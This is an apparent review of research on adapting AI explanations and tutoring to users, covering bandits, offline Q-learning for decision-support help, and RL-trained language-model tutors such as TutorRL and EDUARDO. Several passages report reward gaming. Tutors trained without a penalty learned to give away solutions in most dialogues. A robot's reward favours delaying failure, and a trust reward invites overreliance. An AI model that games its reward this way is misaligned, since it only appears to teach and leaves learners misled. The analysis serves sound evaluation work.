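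Groß, Richter and Wrede (2025), in *SHIFT*, wanted a robot that guides people through tasks to adapt within 100 interactions. Its state combined two levels of mental capacity, three levels of attention (judged from the person's gaze) and five kinds of past performance, giving 30 states. The robot could tell people what to do, what not to do, or both, each with or without a hesitation. These six actions made 180 state-action combinations to learn about. Groß and colleagues used earlier research to merge the 30 states into six, leaving 36 combinations, and to set the starting values. This reduces the data needed, but if the research is wrong about which users need the same help, the policy can't treat those users differently.

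A statistical model can also use results from one state to inform its estimates for similar ones. Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021) point out in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* that if such a model predicts the reward by adding a score for the case to a score for the explanation, the same explanation comes out best in every case. The model therefore has to let the effect of an explanation depend on the case.

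### When a bandit is enough

A plain bandit is enough if one explanation is best for everyone, even if it helps some people more than others. Suppose the advantage of B over A, in percentage points, is

20 − 0.1 × the trainee's last score

B is then better by 15 points for a trainee who scored 50%, and by 11 points for one who scored 90%. The bank should show B to both, so knowing their scores doesn't help. If B's advantage is instead 20 − 0.3 × the last score, B is 5 points better for the first trainee but 7 points worse for the second. The policy should switch from B to A at a score of about 67%.

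Schmucker and colleagues looked for such switches in 1,753 questions, using students' ability estimates, response times and other features. Some forms of help did affect students differently, but the differences may often be too small for personalised choices to work noticeably better than giving everyone the same well-chosen form of help. But in *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (2026), a contextual version of Thompson sampling earned more reward than a plain one on held-out data. That policy chose exercises to increase students' skills, and matching an exercise to a student's ability may matter more than matching a hint.

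A contextual bandit is enough if the choice of explanation now doesn't affect what will work later. Groß and colleagues used Q-learning, which can take later rewards into account, but set the discount factor γ to 0 because each task gave an immediate reward. This in effect made their learner a contextual bandit. In their simulations, raising γ to 0.5 hardly changed the total reward (20.0 compared with 19.6). Setting γ to 0 is riskier when one explanation prepares users for another, as the bank's glossary does, or when users tire of seeing the same kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues applied Q-learning to recorded decisions for a similar reason.

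### Explaining whatever the user predicts worst

Yeung and colleagues tested their policies for explaining the Japanese-character classifier in three experiments with 488 crowd workers in total, some of whom participated only partially. The researchers described the characters as "moon" and "sun" symbols to make participants less likely to use any knowledge of Japanese. The classifier was right 85% of the time.

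The eight explanations used two methods: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier, and prototypes, which are representative examples. Each explanation covered three images, either all correct or all incorrect classifications of one of the characters.

Participants first made predictions without an explanation, after seeing only one example of each character. Then, in each of five rounds, they saw an explanation, rated their satisfaction with it and predicted the classifier's output on twelve images, three of each kind. The ratings and the scores for each kind formed the state, and the total score was the reward. The classifier was wrong on half of the test images, so someone who identified every character correctly would have scored six out of twelve.

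| Menu | Hand-written policy | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Show the map for the kind of case predicted worst | Similar scores |
| Prototypes | Show the prototypes for the kind of case predicted worst | Consistently higher average scores, though gains levelled off |
| Both | As above, using the method the user had found more satisfying | Consistently higher average scores, still rising at the end |

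Scores rose above the starting level in every group. With prototypes and with the combined menu, they rose by more than half a standard deviation under both the hand-written policy and random choice. Practice may account for some of the rise, because people answered questions about the same twelve images six times and there was no group without explanations for comparison. People never saw the correct answers, which should have limited the effect of practice. Scores also varied a lot between people, and Yeung and colleagues conclude only that adapting to the user may help.

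Yeung and colleagues framed the problem as reinforcement learning, but the policies they tested were greedy rules set by hand, which they compared only with random choice. The study therefore provides some support for adapting explanations to the user, but little evidence on whether an algorithm could learn a good policy from the rewards.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. If each round's choice is independent, a user who sees five explanations will on average miss about one of the four kinds of case (4 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.95). A fixed rule that showed the four kinds in turn would miss none, even though it used no information about the user. Yeung and colleagues did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over random choice came from responding to people's mistakes.

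### Other rewards for the same kind of choice

The other designs differ in what the algorithm tries to increase, and some of them never involved a real user.

| Design | What it tries to increase | Tested with people? | Does this measure understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and colleagues | Correct predictions of the classifier | Yes, 488 | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | Helpfulness ratings | Yes, 150, then 524 in a separate test | No, but the separate test did |
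| Lahav and colleagues | Doctors' trust | Yes, 14 | No |
| Behrens and colleagues | A score for the prediction and explanation | No | No |
| Groß and colleagues | Success at the task, discounted by time | No, only simulated users | Partly |

Williams and colleagues tested whether the explanations chosen using ratings also helped people learn. They randomly assigned 524 new participants to see explanations from different sources or only the answers, then gave them new problems without feedback. Accuracy rose 12 percentage points with the system's explanations, 2.7 points with answers alone and about 2 points with explanations that the filter had removed. The system's explanations were not significantly worse than an instructor's.

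In this case, a system rewarded for ratings produced explanations that helped people learn. Ratings may be a better guide when the options are short explanations of the same problem than when one option is a smooth lecture and the other is hard work. The experiment doesn't separate the bandit's contribution from the filter's, but one example suggests that the bandit helped. The new participants gave an average rating of 4.2 to an explanation that had passed the filter, and 5.2 to one that the filter had removed. By then the bandit was already phasing out the explanation rated 4.2 in favour of others, including one that the new participants rated 6.8. Williams and colleagues chose ratings as the reward because they are immediate and less noisy than a learner's next answer. But they warn that people are poor judges of what they know, and suggest using quiz results as a reward in future.

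A trust reward has a more serious problem, because it is the same whether or not the model deserves the trust. Lahav and colleagues used a bandit that favours options whose average reward might plausibly be high, with doctors' ratings of their confidence as the reward. Given one patient who died within a year and one who survived, their network would assign the higher risk to the one who died only about 73% of the time. A policy that made doctors trust every prediction would therefore cause overreliance. Lahav and colleagues reasonably argue that doctors won't use a model they understand but don't trust. A better reward for this purpose would count trust as a success only when the model is right.

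Behrens and colleagues trained a contextual bandit to choose a prediction and an explanation together, using an expert's score of both as the reward. In their tests, a program computed this score by measuring the explanation's similarity to a known correct one, then multiplying by 1 if the prediction was right and by −1 if it was wrong. This reward measures whether the system gives the right reasons, but a reader might still be unable to follow them. The bandit generally learned faster than random choice, although the results on a banknote dataset were less clear.

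Groß and colleagues came closer to a comprehension reward. Their robot gets one score for whether the person understands the task in theory and another for whether they can carry it out. Each score is

score = s × e^(−0.1 × T)

where s is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and T is the time taken. The reward is the average of the two scores. A success after 5 units of time earns 0.61, and a success after 20 units earns 0.14.

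The formula penalizes early failures more than late ones. The robot receives a penalty of 0.61 if a person fails after 5 units of time, but only 0.14 if the person fails after 20. If a person is going to fail anyway, the robot gets a higher reward by delaying the failure. A designer could avoid this by giving every failure the same negative score. The robot also helps during the task, so the reward doesn't measure what the person could do alone.

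In Groß and colleagues' simulations, good starting values did help. When the simulated user behaved as the earlier research predicted, the learner made up for the losses from its early experiments after 42 interactions, compared with 63 when it started from zero. When the user contradicted the research in two ways, the learner took 75 interactions with the good starting values, and had not recovered after 100 when it started from zero. When the user contradicted the research in three ways, neither version recovered within 100 interactions.

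### Choosing examples with a model of the user's beliefs

A system can also adapt without learning from rewards, if it has a model of how explanations change people's beliefs. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, used this approach to teach people how a robot behaves. The ready-made explanations were examples of what the robot does in different situations. The state was an estimate of how strongly the user believed each of several possible accounts of the robot's behaviour, such as different orders for carrying out four rescue tasks. The system asked the user to predict the robot's actions, updated its estimate from the answers, and chose the example that should most increase belief in the true account.

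The model assumes that people follow Bayes' rule when they understand an example and don't change their minds when they don't:

new belief = c × belief after applying Bayes' rule + (1 − c) × old belief

Here c is the chance that the user understands the example. The system estimates c from the share of questions answered correctly. Suppose a user gives the true account a 40% chance, and an example is certain to fit the true account but has a 50% chance of fitting the others. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 57% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5)). If c is 0.5, the model predicts an average belief of 49%.

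In a first study, Qian and colleagues gave 33 people a description of the robot's aims and tested whether the system could infer that description from twelve answers. For the rescue robot, it identified the right description for 12 people and a nearly identical one for another 7. For a robot looking for a charging station, it identified the right description for 2 people and a nearly identical one for another 12. The task was difficult partly because people's answers often didn't match the description they had read.

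A second study tested understanding directly. Thirty students first learned how a robot behaved, then had to learn its new behaviour after a software update. All of them answered questions along the way. Half received six examples chosen for them personally, and the other half received six chosen without using their answers. On a final test of the robot's goals and priorities, the personalised group scored 86% for the charging robot, compared with 71% in the other group, and 88% for the rescue robot, compared with 77%.

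This is better evidence for personalisation than a comparison with random choice would be, because an algorithm also selected the other group's examples. But each group had only 15 students, and the tasks were simple enough for the researchers to list 24 or 32 possible accounts of the robot's behaviour in advance. The bank would have to list the ways its trainees might misunderstand the lending model, and the system could not represent a misunderstanding that was missing from the list.

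## A full case: a policy learned from 142 people and tested on 1,280

Buçinca and colleagues carried out the whole procedure with real people. They collected records from 142 users under an exploratory policy, learned new policies from those records by offline reinforcement learning, and tested the new policies on 1,280 other users in two experiments. They studied decision support, so the users' task was to make decisions, and any learning was a by-product. *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* has since published the work, according to Harvard's engineering school.

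### The task and the four kinds of help

Each question described a fictitious person and offered two sets of exercises, and the user chose the set that suited the person better. An expert in human movement determined the right answers, each of which depended on one of four concepts: the intensity of the exercise, the person's goal, a medical condition, or safety. One question described Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who was obese and wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The first set contained pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the second contained running, dancing and rope skipping. The answer depended on Daniel's goal, because only the first set supports flexibility.

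The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations and explanations themselves instead of using a working model, and they made the recommendations wrong on 25% to 29% of the questions. Explanations for correct recommendations gave a relevant fact ("pilates supports flexibility goals"), while those for wrong ones gave a true but unhelpful fact about an exercise in the worse set, such as that running would make Daniel work as hard as he can.

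The policy chose between four kinds of help:

- no help
- the explanation only, without a recommendation
- the recommendation and the explanation, which is the usual design
- help on demand, where the user can click to see the recommendation and explanation.

### The 64 states

The state had five parts. One was the user's Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Earlier studies had found that it predicts how closely people engage with what an AI shows them. The researchers measured it with four questions and split users into high and low scorers at the median.

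| Part of the state | Possible values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | High or low | Questionnaire |
| Concept that decides the question | Four concepts | The expert's answers |
| Whether the AI is right | Right or wrong | The expert's answers |
| User's record on this concept so far | Above or below 60% correct | Earlier answers, marked at once |
| User's knowledge at the start | Above or below 50% correct | Three questions without help |

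Multiplying the numbers of values gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. With four kinds of help in each state, the algorithm had to learn about 256 combinations of state and help.

### A reward for now and a reward for later

The reward for each decision was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 if not. The second term, d, is 1 if the user correctly answers a later test question on the same concept without help. The weight λ sets how much the later answer counts. Only d is evidence of learning, since a user can answer the current question correctly by copying the AI.

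| Policy | λ | Discount γ | Reward if the user is right now but wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

To collect the records, the researchers gave each user 33 questions on three of the four concepts. Users took a three-question test, answered twelve questions with help, took a second test, answered twelve more with help, and took a third test. Each test had one question per concept and no help. Within a block of twelve, all four questions on a concept came with the same kind of help, which the exploratory policy picked more or less at random. (It picked "no help" less often than the others, on purpose.)

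This design makes the crediting simple. If a user saw only explanations for the four safety questions and then got the safety question on the test right, each of those four decisions received d = 1. The rule is a version of crediting by topic, and it rewards a correct test answer rather than improvement. If a user already knew the answer, whatever help came before still gets the full reward, and only random assignment and the two knowledge items in the state correct for this.

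### One Q-learning step in numbers

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q, for each combination of state and help. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from giving that help now and the best help afterwards. The algorithm goes through the records one at a time and adjusts the matching entry:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state − old Q)

The step size α was 0.1 on the first pass through the records, 0.05 on the second, 0.033 on the third, and so on for 200 passes.

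Suppose a low scorer gets a question about a person's goal, sees only the explanation, and later answers the test question about goals correctly. For the learning policy, r = 1. If the entry is now 2.00 and the highest entry for the next question's state is 2.10, it becomes

2.00 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 2.10 − 2.00) = 2.108

(The entries are invented.) On the tenth pass, the same gap would move the entry by only 0.011.

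For the accuracy policy, γ is 0, so the next state doesn't affect the update. If the entry is 0.60 and the user gets the current question wrong, the entry becomes 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.54. Over many passes, each entry approaches the share of questions that users answered correctly in that state with that help. The finished policy looks up the user's state and gives the help with the highest entry.

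### About 13 records for each combination

The 142 users made 24 decisions each, which gave 3,408 records for 256 combinations. The researchers report an average of 12.7 records per combination and a median of 9, with fewer than three for about 7% of the combinations. Schmucker and colleagues, by comparison, had data from a million students.

If users in some state get 65% of answers right with a certain kind of help, an estimate from 13 answers will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. If all four kinds of help work equally well in that state, the one with the highest estimate will look, on average, about 14 points better than it is. Smaller differences between kinds of help are easy to miss or to get backwards.

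The data on learning are even sparser. Each user answered six test questions after receiving help, for a total of 852 answers, or 3.3 per combination. Each answer counted as the reward for four decisions, which makes the records look more informative than they are.

The researchers used a sample-size calculator for micro-randomised trials to choose the number of users, and it gave 139. They note that this figure is for comparing two kinds of help, and that no sample-size guidelines existed for learning a policy.

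### What the policies chose

The accuracy policy's choice of help depended mainly on whether the AI was right. This table shows how many of the 16 states in each column received each kind of help.

| Help | High scorers, AI right | High scorers, AI wrong | Low scorers, AI right | Low scorers, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Explanation only | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| On demand | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
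| Recommendation and explanation | 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

When the AI was wrong, the policy mostly withheld the AI's advice from high scorers. For low scorers, it gave no help in some of those states and help on demand in others. This may be because low scorers in the records clicked to see the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers, so help on demand was close to no help for them.

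The learning policy differed more between the two groups. For low scorers, it chose the explanation alone in 16 of 32 states and help on demand in 10. For high scorers, it chose the recommendation with the explanation in 17 states and the explanation alone in only one. To check whether this difference was due to chance, Buçinca and colleagues randomly shuffled the high and low labels 1,000 times and trained new policies on each shuffle. The new policies differed between groups as much as the real ones in only 0.2% of shuffles, compared with 10% for the accuracy policy.

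The researchers also retrained the policies without the two items on users' knowledge. The new policies varied less from state to state, which the researchers interpret as a loss of useful personalisation. But removing two items leaves 16 states and about four times as many records per combination, which would also reduce differences due to chance. Only further experiments with people could show which explanation is right, and the researchers judged these too expensive.

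### Testing the policies on new users

The first experiment, with 316 users, compared the accuracy policy and the learning policy with a fixed rule that always gave the recommendation and explanation. Users answered six test questions, then 21 questions with help, then six more test questions. The table gives average scores.

| Experiment 1 | With help: high scorers | With help: low scorers | Test afterwards: high scorers | Test afterwards: low scorers |
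|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 67% | 65% | 63% | 64% |

The second experiment, with 964 users, added the combined policy, random choice among the four kinds of help, and a rule that always gave the explanation alone. Its tests were longer, with nine questions each, and it had only 15 questions with help.

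| Experiment 2 | With help: high scorers | With help: low scorers | Test afterwards: high scorers | Test afterwards: low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Combined policy | 72% | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| Learning policy | 67% | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| Random choice | 68% | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Always explanation only | 69% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |

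Users made significantly better decisions with the accuracy policy than with any of the fixed rules or random choice, in both experiments and in both groups. High scorers in the first experiment and low scorers in the second also did significantly better with it than the AI alone, which was right on 71% of the questions in the first experiment and 73% in the second.

The learning policy did not beat the fixed rules. In the first experiment, low scorers who had used it did better on the final test than those who had used the accuracy policy (66% against 56%, p = 0.02), but only about as well as those who always received the recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, the choice of policy had no significant overall effect on test scores in either group. Among low scorers, always showing the explanation had the highest average. Among high scorers, the learning policy had the lowest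 average of the six and was close to significantly worse than random choice (0.29 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 lower to 0.006 higher).

Ratings would have been misleading here. In the second experiment, high scorers rated their own learning significantly higher with the accuracy policy (3.92 out of 5) than with the learning policy (3.47), but their test scores did not differ significantly.

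### Explanation only taught more and misled more

In the first experiment, when the AI was wrong, users who saw only its explanation answered incorrectly 72% of the time, compared with 63% for those who also saw the recommendation and 58% for those with help on demand. These results suggest that leaving out the recommendation does not reduce overreliance. Earlier research had suggested that leaving it out makes people think, because they still have to reach the decision themselves, which should reduce overreliance if overreliance comes from not thinking.

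The researchers therefore predicted that always showing the explanation alone would increase both learning and overreliance in the second experiment, and it did among low scorers.

| Low scorers, experiment 2 | Test afterwards | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always explanation only | 66% | 76% |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 58% | 59% |

Both differences are only just significant (p = 0.04 each), and the difference in test scores is no longer significant after correction for comparing all six policies. For high scorers, the two rules gave almost the same test scores. Overreliance among high scorers was 67% with the explanation alone and 56% with both the explanation and the recommendation, but this difference was not significant. Some of these errors are not due to the AI, since people working without help got about 40% of the questions wrong.

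Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people can think about an explanation, learn from it, and still find it convincing when it points to the wrong answer. They add that each explanation praised an exercise in one of the two sets, so users may have taken it as a recommendation. The averages support this idea. The figures for low scorers imply that those who saw only explanations were right about 87% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 76% for those who also saw the recommendation. The explanation-only group followed the AI's lead more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An explanation that described both sets, or asked a question, might have taught as much without steering people toward an answer.

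### The accuracy policy knew when the AI was wrong

The accuracy policy's success depends heavily on the part of the state that records whether the AI was right. A deployed system would not have this information. If it did, there would be little need for the user, because with only two sets to choose from, if the AI's choice is wrong, the other is right. The researchers acknowledge that including this information is unrealistic and say they did so to keep other factors from confusing the results. Harvard SEAS describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence, but the experiments did not test that.

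None of the fixed rules used this information, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of knowing the answer. A fairer comparison would be with a hand-written rule that uses the same information, such as "show the recommendation and explanation when the AI is right, and nothing when it is wrong". Nobody tested such a rule, but the published averages allow a rough estimate of its results, assuming that users get 60% right without help.

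| Experiment 2, accuracy with help | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned accuracy policy (measured) | 75% | 77% |
| Recommendation and explanation if the AI is right, otherwise nothing (estimated) | 73% | 72% |
| Explanation only if the AI is right, otherwise nothing (estimated) | 76% | 80% |

One sentence written by a designer might therefore have done about as well as the policy learned from 3,408 records.

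A real system would have to use the AI's confidence instead, and withholding help is then much harder to justify. In the second experiment, high scorers who always saw the recommendation and explanation were right about 78% of the time when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong. If q is the chance that the AI is right, withholding help improves their decisions only when

0.78q + 0.44(1 − q) < 0.60

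which means q must be below about 47%. For low scorers, the threshold is about 54%. But a well-calibrated AI that chooses between two options is never less than 50% sure of its choice, since otherwise it would choose the other one. On these figures, a policy that knew only the AI's confidence would almost never have a good reason to hide its advice. The threshold would be higher if people did better than usual on the questions the AI finds difficult. That is possible in practice, but not in this experiment, where the researchers picked the AI's errors at random.

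Two other parts of the state relied on the expert's answers. The policy received the concept that decided each question and immediate feedback on whether the user's earlier answers were right. Buçinca's team notes that a doctor may learn only much later whether a diagnosis was correct, so a user's record would update more slowly.

The accuracy result is also weak evidence for full reinforcement learning, because with γ set to 0 the policy was in effect a contextual bandit. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that explicitly uses contextual bandits for the same kind of choice. The learning policy was the only one in this study that took future rewards into account, and it did no better than the rules.

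### Why the learning policy did no better

Buçinca and colleagues think the main problem was the kinds of help the algorithm could choose from. They know of only one kind, the explanation alone, that had been shown to teach people in this setting, and only in a single study. On this view, the algorithm found the best help available, but that help was not very good. They also suggest that the second experiment gave people less chance to learn, with five helped questions per concept instead of seven. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a further reason. The task required trade-offs, such as weighing Daniel's goals against his preferences, but the explanations taught only facts about exercises.

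These reasons are plausible and explain why no policy raised test scores by much, but they don't explain what the learning policy did with low scorers. If the explanation alone is the only help that teaches, the best policy is to show it every time. The learning policy did so in only half of the states, and in 13 of the other 16 it gave no help or help on demand, which low scorers seldom opened. Such mistakes are to be expected with an average of 3.3 test answers per combination. The average test scores fit this account. The fixed rule scored 66% and the learning policy 62%, although that gap could be chance.

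The state may have added to the problem, because the user's record on a concept included answers given with help. A user who copied three correct recommendations looked the same as one who had worked out all three answers. With a discount of 0.99, the learning policy gave credit to any help that moved users into states with higher expected rewards. It may therefore have credited easily copied help for knowledge that users did not have, which could be one reason it so often gave high scorers the recommendation.

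The tests were also too short to detect modest effects. The reported effect sizes imply that final test scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With about 70 low scorers per policy, the second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 or 9 points, about the size of the biggest gap in the table. It would usually have missed a real advantage of 4 points for one policy.

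It is unclear how much anyone learned from the AI, because neither experiment had a group that worked without help throughout. Practice could account for any improvement. People took the final test at the end of the session, which typically lasted about 14 minutes in the second experiment, and nobody was tested again later.

The researchers could use the existing records to check how much of the problem was sparse data. They could randomly split the 142 users into two halves, train a policy on each, and count how often the two policies choose the same help. If each kind of help were equally likely, the policies would agree by chance in a quarter of the states. If they agree only slightly more often than that, the records are too few to learn from, and a better menu alone would not be enough.

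## Training a language model to write the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that their learning policy did poorly because none of its four kinds of help taught people much. A language model can write a new explanation for the mistake a trainee has just made, instead of choosing from a fixed menu. But the designer can no longer check every explanation before a user sees it, and the learning methods used for menus stop working. Thompson sampling and Q-learning keep an estimate for each option, so they need to try the same option many times, and a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

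The policy is now the language model. The state is the text so far, including the problem and anything the user has written. An action is an explanation or, in a dialogue, one of the tutor's turns. The reward usually comes once, at the end, when the user takes a test.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train Intuitor and the StudentSim-trained chess tutor. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't need an estimate for each option.

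1. Choose a problem. The model writes a group of explanations for it, or holds a group of complete dialogues about it with a simulated user.
2. Give each explanation or dialogue one reward.
3. Calculate its advantage:

   advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Adjust the parameters to make every token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a dialogue, skip the user's words, which the model didn't write.
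5. Repeat with new problems. Designers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the bank's model writes four explanations of one loan decision, which raise a simulated trainee's test score by 5, 20, 10 and 5 points. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 6.1, so the advantages are −0.8, +1.6, 0 and −0.8. The update makes the second explanation more likely and the first and last less likely. Comparing explanations of the same decision is fairer than comparing across decisions, where any explanation of an easy case would look good.

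Dividing by the standard deviation is risky when the test is noisy. If the four explanations are equally good but their scores happen to differ by a point or two, the division produces advantages as large as if the differences were real. GRPO also gives every turn in a dialogue the same credit, so training needs many dialogues to distinguish a tutor's good questions from its rambling.

Such training therefore needs a very large number of test answers. For example, *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes EDUARDO, a method for training maths tutors. Each update uses 256 dialogues, and the student answers the test question 16 times after each dialogue, so a typical run of 100 updates uses about 410,000 test answers. This takes 10 to 12 hours with a model as the student.

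### Making the right answer probable

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a model to write explanations for other models to learn from. Developers often teach a small model to reason by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions. But the stronger model was trained to solve problems, and its solutions may be hard to learn from. Cetin and colleagues' Reinforcement-Learned Teachers receive both the question and the correct answer, and only have to explain how to get from one to the other.

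A frozen student model then reads the question and the explanation. The first part of the reward depends on the probability it gives to each token of the correct answer:

answer score = average log probability + α × lowest log probability

Suppose the answer has two tokens, and after reading the explanation the student assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average log probability is −0.40. If a better explanation raises the second probability to 0.8, the average rises to −0.16. In a long answer, one very unlikely token has little effect on the average, so the reward also includes a term for the lowest token probability, weighted by α.

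Like a confidence reward, this score is made of probabilities, but they come from the reader rather than the writer and concern an answer known to be correct. It is also available for every explanation, however bad, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives no guidance until the model first succeeds.

The answer score alone would reward an explanation that simply repeated the answer. The second part therefore penalises text that the student couldn't have anticipated from the question. For each token of the explanation, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities, given the question and the answer, and the student's, given only the question:

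leap penalty = average divergence + α × largest divergence

reward = answer score − λ × leap penalty

λ is the weight of the penalty. If the answer appears in an explanation without anything leading up to it, the divergence at that point is large. When the parts of the reward were badly balanced, training produced repetitive or overlong explanations.

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on fewer than 17,000 maths and programming problems, then fine-tuned new students on its explanations. They compared these students with others fine-tuned on edited solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores on two sets of maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

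| Student and number of examples | Before | With R1's solutions | With the trained teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better in every row, even with students much larger than itself. The gaps with 17,000 examples are less certain, because one of the maths sets has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

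Cetin and colleagues also trained a model of the same size to solve problems rather than explain solutions. They fine-tuned students on its raw solutions and then gave those students ordinary reinforcement learning. These students averaged 38.6%, below both the 40.8% for a student that skipped the fine-tuning and the 50.5% for one that started with the trained teacher's explanations.

The researchers also checked whether the reward predicted learning. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, they had it write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and the students' results was over 0.89. This is a good test of any simulated reward, although here the students and the model that supplied the reward were from the same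 family. All the learners in the study were models fine-tuned on at least a thousand explanations, which is very different from a person reading one.

### Retesting the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor that holds a whole conversation. Later work calls it TutorRL. The tutor had 7 billion parameters, and the student was a frozen model with 8 billion that could solve each problem between 1% and 60% of the time. They talked for up to 16 turns, and then the student tried the same problem again several times with the dialogue still in view. Another model judged whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

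reward = share of final attempts that were correct − λ if any judgement was negative

If the student can see the dialogue during the final attempt, the easiest way for the model to get a correct attempt is to state the answer. The penalty λ must therefore be large enough that stating the answer gets less reward than guiding the student. For example, if telling the student the answer leads to 100% correct attempts and guiding leads to 50%, a λ of 0.25 gives telling a reward of 0.75 and guiding 0.50. Raising λ to 0.75 reduces the reward for telling to 0.25, while guiding still gets 0.50.

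Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor for each of several penalty values and tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family.

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
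| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this but lowered the solve rate by about five points. Above 0.5, the trade-off is less regular. The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained with 1.0, so chance differences between training runs probably matter about as much as small changes in the penalty. A designer would have to train several tutors to find a good setting.

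The solve rate also doesn't show whether a student learned the method or copied the answer. Some tutors trained with a low penalty left the student only a trivial step, such as "2+3=?". Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they have not validated their method with real students, and that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems.

### EDUARDO: a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

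Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, changed the test. The "assistance dilemma" of their title is that a student gets stuck with too little help and has nothing left to work out with too much. They wanted a reward that would not increase if the student was simply told the answer.

First, they tested the student on a different problem that needs the same method. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each training problem with new numbers or a new story, then solve the new version in a fresh session to check the answer. The student, the same frozen model as in TutorRL, tried each new problem 16 times in advance, which gave its pre-test score. The researchers rejected new problems that were too easy, or were much harder or easier than the original, leaving 8,671 pairs. In one pair, the tutored problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53), and the test problem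 is to find the same sum for 34,034 (50).

Second, before the post-test, a program replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", so the student sees only its own side of the dialogue.

Third, they added two pass-or-fail checks, which they call gates. A judge model reads each dialogue and votes three times on each gate.

- The correctness gate fails if the tutor says something false, leaves a student's error uncorrected or gets the student to repeat dictated text.
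- The handover gate fails if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Phrasing a hint as a question is no excuse.

The gain is the normalised learning gain if the student's score rose, and the raw change if it fell. The final reward is then

- gain × efficiency, if the dialogue passes both gates and the gain is positive
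- the gain alone, if it passes both gates and the gain is zero or negative
- −0.2, if it fails either gate.

Efficiency is 1 unless the tutor's turns are too long. The budget for each turn is 150 tokens of visible text and 512 tokens of private reasoning. A turn that exceeds a budget by half counts at 80%, and one that uses twice the budget counts at 50%. Each turn is weighted by its length, so a tutor can't offset a long turn by adding short filler turns.

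### Scoring one dialogue

One of the published pairs starts with this problem: m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, so what is m² − 2m + 1? The test problem says that r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10. The student solved the test problem in 6 of its 16 advance attempts, so its pre-test score is 0.375. (The dialogue below is invented, as are its results.)

The student first uses the quadratic formula to find m and gets confused by the square roots. The tutor asks it to write out the information the equation gives about m and compare that with the expression in the question. The student writes that m² − 2m = 7, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8. The tutor asks why it didn't need to find m. The student replies that the expression contains the same m² − 2m as the equation, so it could replace that part with 7. The tutor then ends the conversation.

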